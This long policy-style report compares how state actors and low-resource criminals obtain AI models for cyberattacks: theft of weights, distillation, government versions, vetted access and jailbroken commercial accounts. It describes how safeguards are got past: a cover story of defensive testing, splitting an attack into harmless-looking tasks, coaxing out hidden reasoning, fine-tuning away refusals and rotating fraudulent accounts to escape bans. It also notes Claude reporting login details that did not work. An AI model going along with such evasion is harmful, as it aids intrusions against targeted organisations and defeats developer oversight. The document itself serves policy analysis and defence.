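# Differences in model access between state actors and low-resource criminals

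## What model access means and how attackers are ranked

Model access means which version of a trained AI model a user can run, through what channel, and under whose control. It matters in cybersecurity because attackers now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, to find flaws in software, write malicious code and carry out intrusions. An intelligence service may run a model that its own country built or that its officers stole, while a lone fraudster is more likely to misuse an ordinary paid account or download a free model. A company or government institute that tests a model's hacking ability therefore has to decide which kind of attacker the test represents.

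### Weights and who holds them

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then turn a user's input into an output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, gives figures that show why the file is worth stealing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which are fragments of text about three quarters of a word long. Someone who steals the file avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

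The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers reach the model only through an interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that nobody can recall weights after release. It also puts the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks, a gap known as the open-weight lag.

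*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of access that runs from systems a company reserves for internal use, through hosted access, to full release of weights, data and code. Publishing the weights is the important step, because the developer can then no longer tighten filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down. The internal end of the spectrum also matters, because "frontier" models, meaning the most capable at a given date, may include some that no outsider has used.

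### The layers of safeguards

Developers of closed-weight models use several safeguards to make harmful answers harder to get. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the international report, sorts these safeguards by the stage at which they act.

Refusal training comes first. People rate the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they rated well. Developers also devise their own attacks and train the model to resist them. All of this training changes the model's weights, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights file.

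Filters act while the model is in use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its filters classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. Account monitoring works over a longer period, with staff and software looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. The company can ban the customer behind them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required all traffic on its most capable class of models to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that no single request would reveal.

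Every layer can fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safeguarded model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Defences have improved since. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on all kinds of requests, although British government testers had made progress towards one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. That plan depends on the third layer, because slowing attackers down only helps if someone is monitoring them.

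A downloaded model includes its refusal training but not the developer's filters or monitoring. The filters are separate programs on the developer's servers, and monitoring needs traffic through those servers, which someone running the weights on their own machine doesn't send. That person can also train the model further on a small set of chosen examples (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says such safeguards can be removed from open-weight models quickly and cheaply.

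All of this applies equally to stolen weights. Someone who steals weights is in the same position regarding safeguards as someone who downloads them, but the thief may have a frontier model, while the downloader is limited to what developers have chosen to publish.

### Uplift, elicitation and model condition

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with a model than with the next best means available. Anthropic uses the word for help towards serious harm that a malicious actor could not have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Zhang discusses a related term, "marginal risk", and points out the main difficulty, that any such comparison needs an agreed baseline. The baseline also changes with the attacker. An amateur's next best means may be a web search or last year's downloadable model, whereas an intelligence agency can give the job to its own specialists.

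So the same model can greatly increase what an amateur can do while saving an agency only a few weeks. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that well-resourced groups may get less immediate value from these tools but could still do great harm with them, although company safety frameworks mostly set their thresholds around low-skilled actors.

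Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability, through methods such as better tools, more attempts or further training. It can change results considerably even when the weights stay the same. When Anthropic gave two of its models file-based memory for the card game *Slay the Spire*, the newer model's performance improved three times as much as the older one's. A test without the memory would have understated the difference between them. Attackers also do elicitation, and a syndicate with programmers and months to work will do more of it than a teenager working for a weekend.

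The model condition is the full setup of a test: the model version, active safeguards, tools, and token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt. Two tests of "the same model" under different conditions can support opposite conclusions about risk without either being wrong.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

The most widely reused ranking of attackers comes from RAND, which needed one in order to say how strong an AI company's defences should be. It ranks operations by the resources behind them, in five levels of "operational capacity":

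- OC1, amateur attempts: one person with some limited professional expertise in security, several days, up to $1,000, and no infrastructure prepared beforehand.
- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts: one broadly capable security specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000, and personal infrastructure already in place.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, and major attack infrastructure. The level also takes in disloyal employees, who have far less money and manpower but start inside the building.
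- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations, a year, up to $10 million, and state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications.
- OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades.

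Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study, reprinted these definitions with the same figures.

Lone criminals fall into OC1 and OC2, organised crime groups into OC3, and states into OC4 and OC5. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the lower levels in much the same way. Its OC1 attacker is a lone amateur who tricks people by email, its OC2 attackers work alone or in groups of two or three, and its OC3 attackers are syndicates of about ten people and some ransomware affiliates.

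The OC3 criminals and the OC4 state team have the same budget per person, $100,000, but the criminals spend it in months and the state team over a year. The state's advantages are a larger team, standing infrastructure and protection from prosecution.

The figures are also for a single operation, and a state runs many. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It also warns that these actors build tools once and reuse them, so each additional attack costs far less than developing the capability did. Likewise, a government that has paid to train an AI model does not charge the training to each intrusion, so an operation with a $10 million ceiling can still use a model that cost hundreds of millions.

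RAND acknowledges that its levels are a simplification. They are thresholds on a continuum, and they combine funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and inside access into a single scale on which each level includes everything below it. Zhang proposes six separate attributes instead: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. These better describe a brilliant loner or a rich gang with no technical staff, but the single scale is easier to use and good enough for a first sorting.

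AI makes the scale harder to apply because a model can give skill and speed to someone who has few other resources. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, a news report from July 2026, cites research by the security company Sygnia on a lone hacker who used AI to finish in 72 hours a cloud attack that would normally have taken weeks. Moving this hacker up a level because of that result would count the AI twice, once in the level and again in the uplift, which is what the model adds. The level should describe the attacker without the model.

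### Routes of access

An attacker can get access to a capable model in eight ways, some of which need explaining. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A government version is a model that a developer supplies to a state, with fewer restrictions than the public version. A trusted access programme offers vetted users a more capable or less restricted model. According to Axios, underground tools include jailbroken versions of frontier models and models that criminals built themselves.

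In the table, "yes" means that an attacker at that level can realistically use the route, and "limited" means that only some attackers can use it, or only in unusual circumstances. The entries are judgements based on RAND's resource figures and the evidence discussed below the table.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training | No | No | No | Limited | Yes | Chips, staff and a national budget |
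| Theft of weights | No | No | Limited | Limited | Yes | Inside help and the developer's security |
| Distillation | No | No | Limited | Yes | Yes | Volume of queries before detection; means to train |
| Government version | No | No | No | Limited | Limited | The state's relations with a developer |
| Trusted access | No | No | Limited | Limited | Limited | A place, or a foothold, in an approved organisation |
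| Misused commercial account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Filters, monitoring and bans |
| Open-weight download | Limited | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardware and technical skill |
| Underground tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Limited | The model underneath; states have better options |

The entries for theft are based on scores that RAND gathered from experts, who rated how likely a single operation was to succeed at each step that might contribute to stealing weights. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for the three lower levels, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Bribing an existing employee scored 4 at OC3, so theft is also possible for a syndicate. But the experts assumed an average technology company with basic security, and a real theft requires several steps. The thief must then find machines able to run a model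 whose weights may take up terabytes.

The table's scores for distillation differ from those of RAND's experts, who gave it 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 across the five levels. RAND noted in 2024 that this kind of attack could change very rapidly, and by June 2026 Anthropic had identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. A state can plainly attempt distillation, though the attempt may fail or produce a copy that falls short of the original.

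Nearly all criminals are in the bottom three rows, where they must choose between a strong model with safeguards and a weaker one without them. So far, many prefer the one with safeguards. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require considerable expertise and computing power. A state may be able to avoid this choice, since the access described in the upper rows can include a frontier model with few or no safeguards.

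### One model in two hands

Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable is open to every customer, and its classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks. In version 5, launched in June 2026, Fable sent flagged requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to vetted defenders with those cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same pairing, and organisations now apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

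Suppose two people want a working attack on the same piece of software. One has a Fable account, and the other has got inside an organisation approved for Mythos. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, with the classifiers set to block outright, the model made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. Nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards, so the result applies to a naive attacker. A determined one would spend time on jailbreaks and risk losing the account. The person with access to Mythos can just ask it for the attack.

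Attackers also differ in how much they can spend. Version 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output. An OC1 attacker who spent the entire $1,000 on output would get 25 million tokens, and an OC3 syndicate could buy a thousand times as many. An experienced crew is also better than a beginner at telling whether the attack code works, getting it to the target and avoiding arrest.

More than 95 percent of early Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to the older model, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. A benchmark in mathematics or ordinary programming would therefore give both products the same score. A hacking benchmark run on the model without its classifier would also give a single score, which would not account for the classifier, the cost of use or the user.

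## How states train, copy, steal or borrow models

A state that wants a hacking model without anyone else's filters can train, copy or steal one, then train it further on secret material. But in most publicly known state-linked operations, the hackers used commercial models, often the same ones that criminals use.

### Training at home

A frontier training run needs many specialised chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 run of 2024, one of the best documented, used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors and over 15 trillion tokens of text, and Meta credited several hundred people. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model that year on 2,048 less capable chips for about $5.6 million, but that figure covers only chip rental for the final run and leaves out the earlier research. Frontier runs have since grown, and they now need more than text because developers also train models on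 tasks with checkable answers. Training a model to hack this way requires a large supply of flawed programs for it to attack.

Only the United States and China have several companies at or near this level. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, lists seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Their weak point is chips. Lawfare, an American law and security publication, reports that DeepSeek delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, then went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek puts V4 about three to six months behind the best models.

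A 2017 Chinese law obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work, and according to Remler, China's rules on AI services give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. The policy of military-civil fusion aims to pass civilian advances on to the armed forces. Remler acknowledges that friction slows this in practice, but thinks no Chinese company could refuse a request from the state.

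This claim may matter less than it seems, because most of these companies publish their weights. A gang in another country can download Moonshot's Kimi models as easily as a Chinese agency can. The law does give the agency a way to get an unreleased model early or borrow the engineers who trained it, but there is little public evidence that the security services have done either for hacking.

The available evidence shows officials using ordinary products. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes how Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, which let Anthropic see who was asking. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted Moonshot's Kimi to check camera footage of a tracked person for abnormal behaviour. DeepSeek's users included engineers building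 a case system for a city police bureau and an IT operator handling data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence. None of this was hacking, and all of these people were unknowingly sending their data to an American company. Officials with a special government model for such work would presumably have used it instead.

### Copying through distillation

In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood described distillation in three steps: create fraudulent accounts, query the target model in bulk, and train another model on the answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers that run thousands of accounts on false identities or stolen payment cards. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one reseller network ran more than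 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

The queries then target a chosen skill, such as programming or using software tools. Copyists particularly want the model's reasoning, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from an answer alone. For this reason, Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, but Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had tricked it into writing out the full version. Copyists can also train a model on grades from the stronger one, as DeepSeek did by having Claude grade answers against a rubric.

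Anthropic has published most of the numbers. The table shows how many exchanges (a request and its answer) Anthropic attributed to each company in its February and September reports.

| Developer | February 2026 report | September 2026 report | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one network |
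| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | Part of about 24,000 in February |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Part of about 24,000 in February |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Over 1,500 |

The February total of about 24,000 accounts also includes Moonshot's. Anthropic wrote separately to US lawmakers in June about Alibaba. Lawfare gives the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period partly overlaps with the later count, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account, which a busy programming agent could plausibly reach on its own.

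Zhipu used most of its three million exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already extracted, so a large number of exchanges does not necessarily mean much skill was copied.

The US government has largely taken the companies' side. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China-based entities of running industrial-scale campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that these let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It dated the copying to at least late 2024 and said it was "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious'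 AI distillation*, 2026). The agencies also called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Beijing rejects these accusations, and a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the allegations are groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique used across the industry, including by American companies. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic was trying to kick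 away the ladder. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying logged Claude conversations from data vendors.

Some of the doubts come from outside the Chinese government. The most disputed claim concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in the summer. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who said that evidence was lacking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the charge either when The Next Web published *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*, though OpenAI had made a similar accusation by the end of September. Fable 5 came out in June, and people were already arguing about K3 in July, so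 any Fable data must have been added late in K3's training.

There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese developers queried Claude on a huge scale. Anthropic traced accounts to named researchers and matched the traffic to one company's product plans. But the logs are from Anthropic, which campaigns for the chip export controls that it says these findings support. It is much harder to determine how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from copying, and nobody has publicly answered that question.

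### Whether copying transfers hacking skill

The cyber risk from a copied model depends on whether it can hack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives a reason to think that this skill transfers poorly. British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading US models at writing exploits, despite its strong results on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so answers collected from Claude would include few examples of such work. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so they measured a skill that ordinary customers could not have collected.

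The explanation fits the results, but Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on cyber training. Anthropic also reports research of its own that points the other way. It found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over to nearly every task. Both accounts can be partly right, with copied reasoning giving a model some of its ability and direct practice supplying the rest.

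Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which followed K3 by a few weeks, supports that reading. Before its release, Zhipu staff turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect Fable's solutions, but Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much that they gave up. They switched to two models whose safeguards they judged to be weaker: the top model of another American developer, which Anthropic does not name, and the older Claude Opus 4.6, which they used mainly to grade the other model's answers. Zhipu also trained GLM-5.3 directly by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws and came close to it at exploiting them. Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking.

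Nobody outside Zhipu can say how much of this came from copying and how much from practice. Still, K3's weakness now seems to come from what Moonshot trained it on rather than from a limit on copied models in general. Filters protect the model behind them, but a copier can copy whichever strong model has the weakest filters.

### Stealing the weights

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to reach a machine that stores them or has loaded them into memory to answer customers, then move a very large file out unnoticed. Stealing a customer's access key achieves much less, since the thief can only send requests to the model until someone cancels the key. In one case from Anthropic's September report, a Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI vendor's test environment, took its keys for several companies' models, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted to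 use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed, and none got into Anthropic's own systems.

RAND's 2024 study matched each of its five attacker levels with a level of security that should stop it. Ordinary good practice, such as prompt updates and strong logins, is meant to stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals. Against syndicates and disloyal insiders, RAND wants developers to keep weights on a few tightly controlled systems, give fewer people access, and run a programme to catch insiders. Stopping standard state operations takes considerably more. For the top state operations, RAND's measures include fully isolated networks, purpose-built hardware and physical limits on how fast data can leave. A one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second, but more than 11 days at a megabyte per second. RAND thought at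 the time that no company could reach this highest level without government help, and that the work would take years.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, but Meta had already given it to outside researchers on request. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, but the files concerned chips and data-centre software. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a successful spy service would keep quiet and the victim might never find out. Still, an assessor who assumes theft is relying on RAND's estimates of what states could do rather than on a known case.

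### Training further on secret material

Intelligence services have training material that no AI company has. They hold exploits for flaws that the software's makers don't know about (zero-days), and records of what their operators typed during past intrusions and what happened next. A model can learn from each exploit paired with the flawed code. The records show how an experienced person recovers when a tool fails or a defender reacts, which public training data rarely covers. An agency could also build replicas of a target's network and reward the model whenever it gets in.

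A state that wants to train a model on its own secret exploits needs the model's weights, since no agency would upload its best exploits to a foreign company's servers. It is uncertain how much this training would help. Even a large agency's stock of exploits is tiny for a training dataset, and many exploits stop working once the vendor issues a patch. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that further training on cyber tasks can help, but Z.ai has its own frontier programme. There is almost no public evidence of a state doing the same with secret data.

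The nearest example did not involve changing any model's weights. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who kept a growing knowledge base of flaws and past attacks and had Claude consult it while examining network equipment. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and although some of their collection work matched state intelligence priorities, Anthropic does not name a government sponsor. The group got much of the benefit of private records just by giving them to an ordinary commercial model. However, this let Anthropic see what they were doing, and it banned them.

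### State hackers on ordinary accounts

The best-known evidence that states do not always have the best models is a November 2025 report by Anthropic. It described how a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

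These hackers could have used Chinese models, which had weaker safeguards and involved no reporting to an American company. They jailbroke Claude instead, presumably because it did the job better.

Russian operators made a similar choice. In its September report, Anthropic describes a group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage team. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Across all the cyber cases in the report, both state-linked and criminal, the attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

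The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 relied on free software. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports findings by Dream, an Israeli security company, that over four days eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, searched for flaws and changed tactics when blocked. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that the attacker had built the tool from two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and that the operation spread to the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies.

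Dream suspects Chinese hackers, but its post did not name the government they attacked. Taiwan confirmed the attack a day later in a statement that did not mention China, according to Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). "Open-source" here describes the agent software, which gives a model tools and instructions. This software can run on either a closed-weight model or a downloaded one, so it does not reveal which kind the hackers used.

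OpenAI's reports on state-linked users are mostly about propaganda. In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). A June report covered China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT to stir up American opposition to data centres. This effort achieved practically nothing, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*.

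Cases like these show that some state hackers use ordinary commercial models, but not that states have nothing better. Anthropic and OpenAI can see only the people who use their services, so an agency running a private model on its own machines would never appear in their reports. An intelligence agency might well save its best model for its most important targets and have contractors use paid commercial accounts. Anthropic therefore goes too far in concluding from such cases that AI has made state hackers and criminals similarly capable, and that intent now distinguishes them more than sophistication does.

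Attackers with access to the same model can still differ in capability. The Russian group had a set of exploits for breaking into iPhones, and it compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. A criminal with the same Claude subscription would still lack most of these capabilities.

### States without a frontier developer

North Korea and Iran have capable hackers but no AI developer anywhere near the frontier, so they depend on foreign AI services and downloaded models. Google's February 2026 threat tracker described a North Korean group using its Gemini model to profile valuable targets and plan campaigns, and the Iranian group APT42 using it to research people and prepare convincing ways to approach them. Google had not seen state groups achieve a breakthrough with such tools. Any fraudster might give a chatbot the same tasks, and the two states face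 much the same obstacles as a fraudster. Anthropic, for example, can demand proof of identity when an account seems to be operating from an unsupported country such as Iran.

State-backed actors keep a state's advantages, such as protection from arrest. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false names, and Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some had used Claude to get and keep these jobs. Such workers may gain access to an employer's AI accounts, and perhaps one day to a more restricted model.

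For these countries, the most capable model without outside controls is usually the best one that someone else has published, which today is often Chinese. If a Chinese developer builds a near-frontier model, whether by copying or by its own training, and releases the weights, Iran can download them the same day as everyone else. China's own agencies may get access sooner. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, and in the meantime offered the model only to selected security partners.

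Russia falls between China and countries such as Iran and North Korea. It has domestic developers such as Sber and Yandex, but the operators Anthropic caught were using Claude. So state actors differ in the access they have. An assessor can reasonably assume that China's top services have unrestricted use of a model some months behind the frontier, and that a major theft would close the gap. For Iran or North Korea, it is safer to assume a patient, well-protected team using a published model or a jailbroken commercial one.

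## Government versions and vetted access to less restricted models

A frontier developer can supply a friendly government with a less restricted model, so that government may not need to train, copy or steal one. Developers now make similar arrangements with security companies, power utilities and individual researchers. The best documented arrangements are those of two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

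### How a developer loosens a model

The simplest change is to the usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission. It also allows the company to agree different limits with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. However, a model may still refuse requests that the policy permits. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

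A developer can also switch off the filters without retraining the model, whereas reducing refusals means training another version. Finally, the developer can put the model on a classified network, where the developer's staff can no longer monitor how people use it.

The known arrangements combine these methods differently.

| Arrangement | Usage policy | Refusal training | Filters | Where it runs |
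|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Loosened by contract | Reduced for classified material | A monitor that cannot block anything | Government systems, including top secret ones |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Standard policy plus programme rules | Same underlying model as Fable | Loosened according to the customer's tier | Anthropic's service and commercial clouds |
| Daybreak Blue | Authorised defensive work | Unchanged | Cyber filters removed | OpenAI's service |
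| Daybreak Red | Authorised work, including exploits | Reduced by further training | Reduced | OpenAI's service |

### Claude Gov and OpenAI's government work

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they handle intelligence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data better than the ordinary models, and refuse less when given classified material. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a source who said the models can run in top secret environments.

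The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that Anthropic and the government did not dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during a conversation, whereas Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

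As of January 2026, the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not directly see what the department was doing.

A Pentagon hacker using Claude Gov therefore had written permission, no live filter and no monitoring by the developer. The only remaining obstacle was whatever refusal training Anthropic had left in the models, and Anthropic has not published how they respond to a request to attack a foreign network. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* reports that Anthropic lists cyber operations among the ways defence and intelligence agencies use Claude, but the term covers defence as well as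 attack.

OpenAI launched a government programme in June 2025 with a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks. It said it would run them from the cloud and keep control of its safeguards. If so, military users of OpenAI's models face more restrictions than users of Claude Gov, but outsiders cannot verify the arrangement.

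### The Pentagon dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace its usage limits with permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing laws were not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

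On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be labeled a supply chain risk and cut off from the department and its contractors. He also raised the possibility of declaring Claude essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling the company to supply it without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the department told its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

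The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate challenge under a different procurement law, decided that Hegseth had stayed within his authority. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case on 13 October, and it was still open in November, according to the summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A rehearing is likely, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

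The government's supporters object to a supplier setting any terms for the military. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. "Veto" is too strong a word for a contract term that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department had a more general reason to worry, because a developer decides how each new version of its model behaves. But the government conceded in court that this is no more true of Claude than of any other AI model whose workings users cannot inspect.

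The department already had permission for offensive cyber operations, so hacking was never in dispute. The dispute matters here mainly because it shows how insecure access can be when a state depends on a vendor. In under two weeks, the Pentagon went from being a valued customer to ordering Claude's removal. A state that holds a model's weights does not face that risk.

The government has nonetheless remained interested in Anthropic's strongest models. The district court noted in August that officials were still discussing the use of Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the US government among the recipients of Mythos 5. This is evidence of access, but it does not establish that an intelligence agency has used Mythos to break into anything, since an agency looking for flaws in its own networks would want the same model.

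### Mythos for selected defenders

Anthropic first offered a Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Anthropic wanted organisations with important software to find and fix flaws in it before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

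Access to Mythos has since become much wider. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
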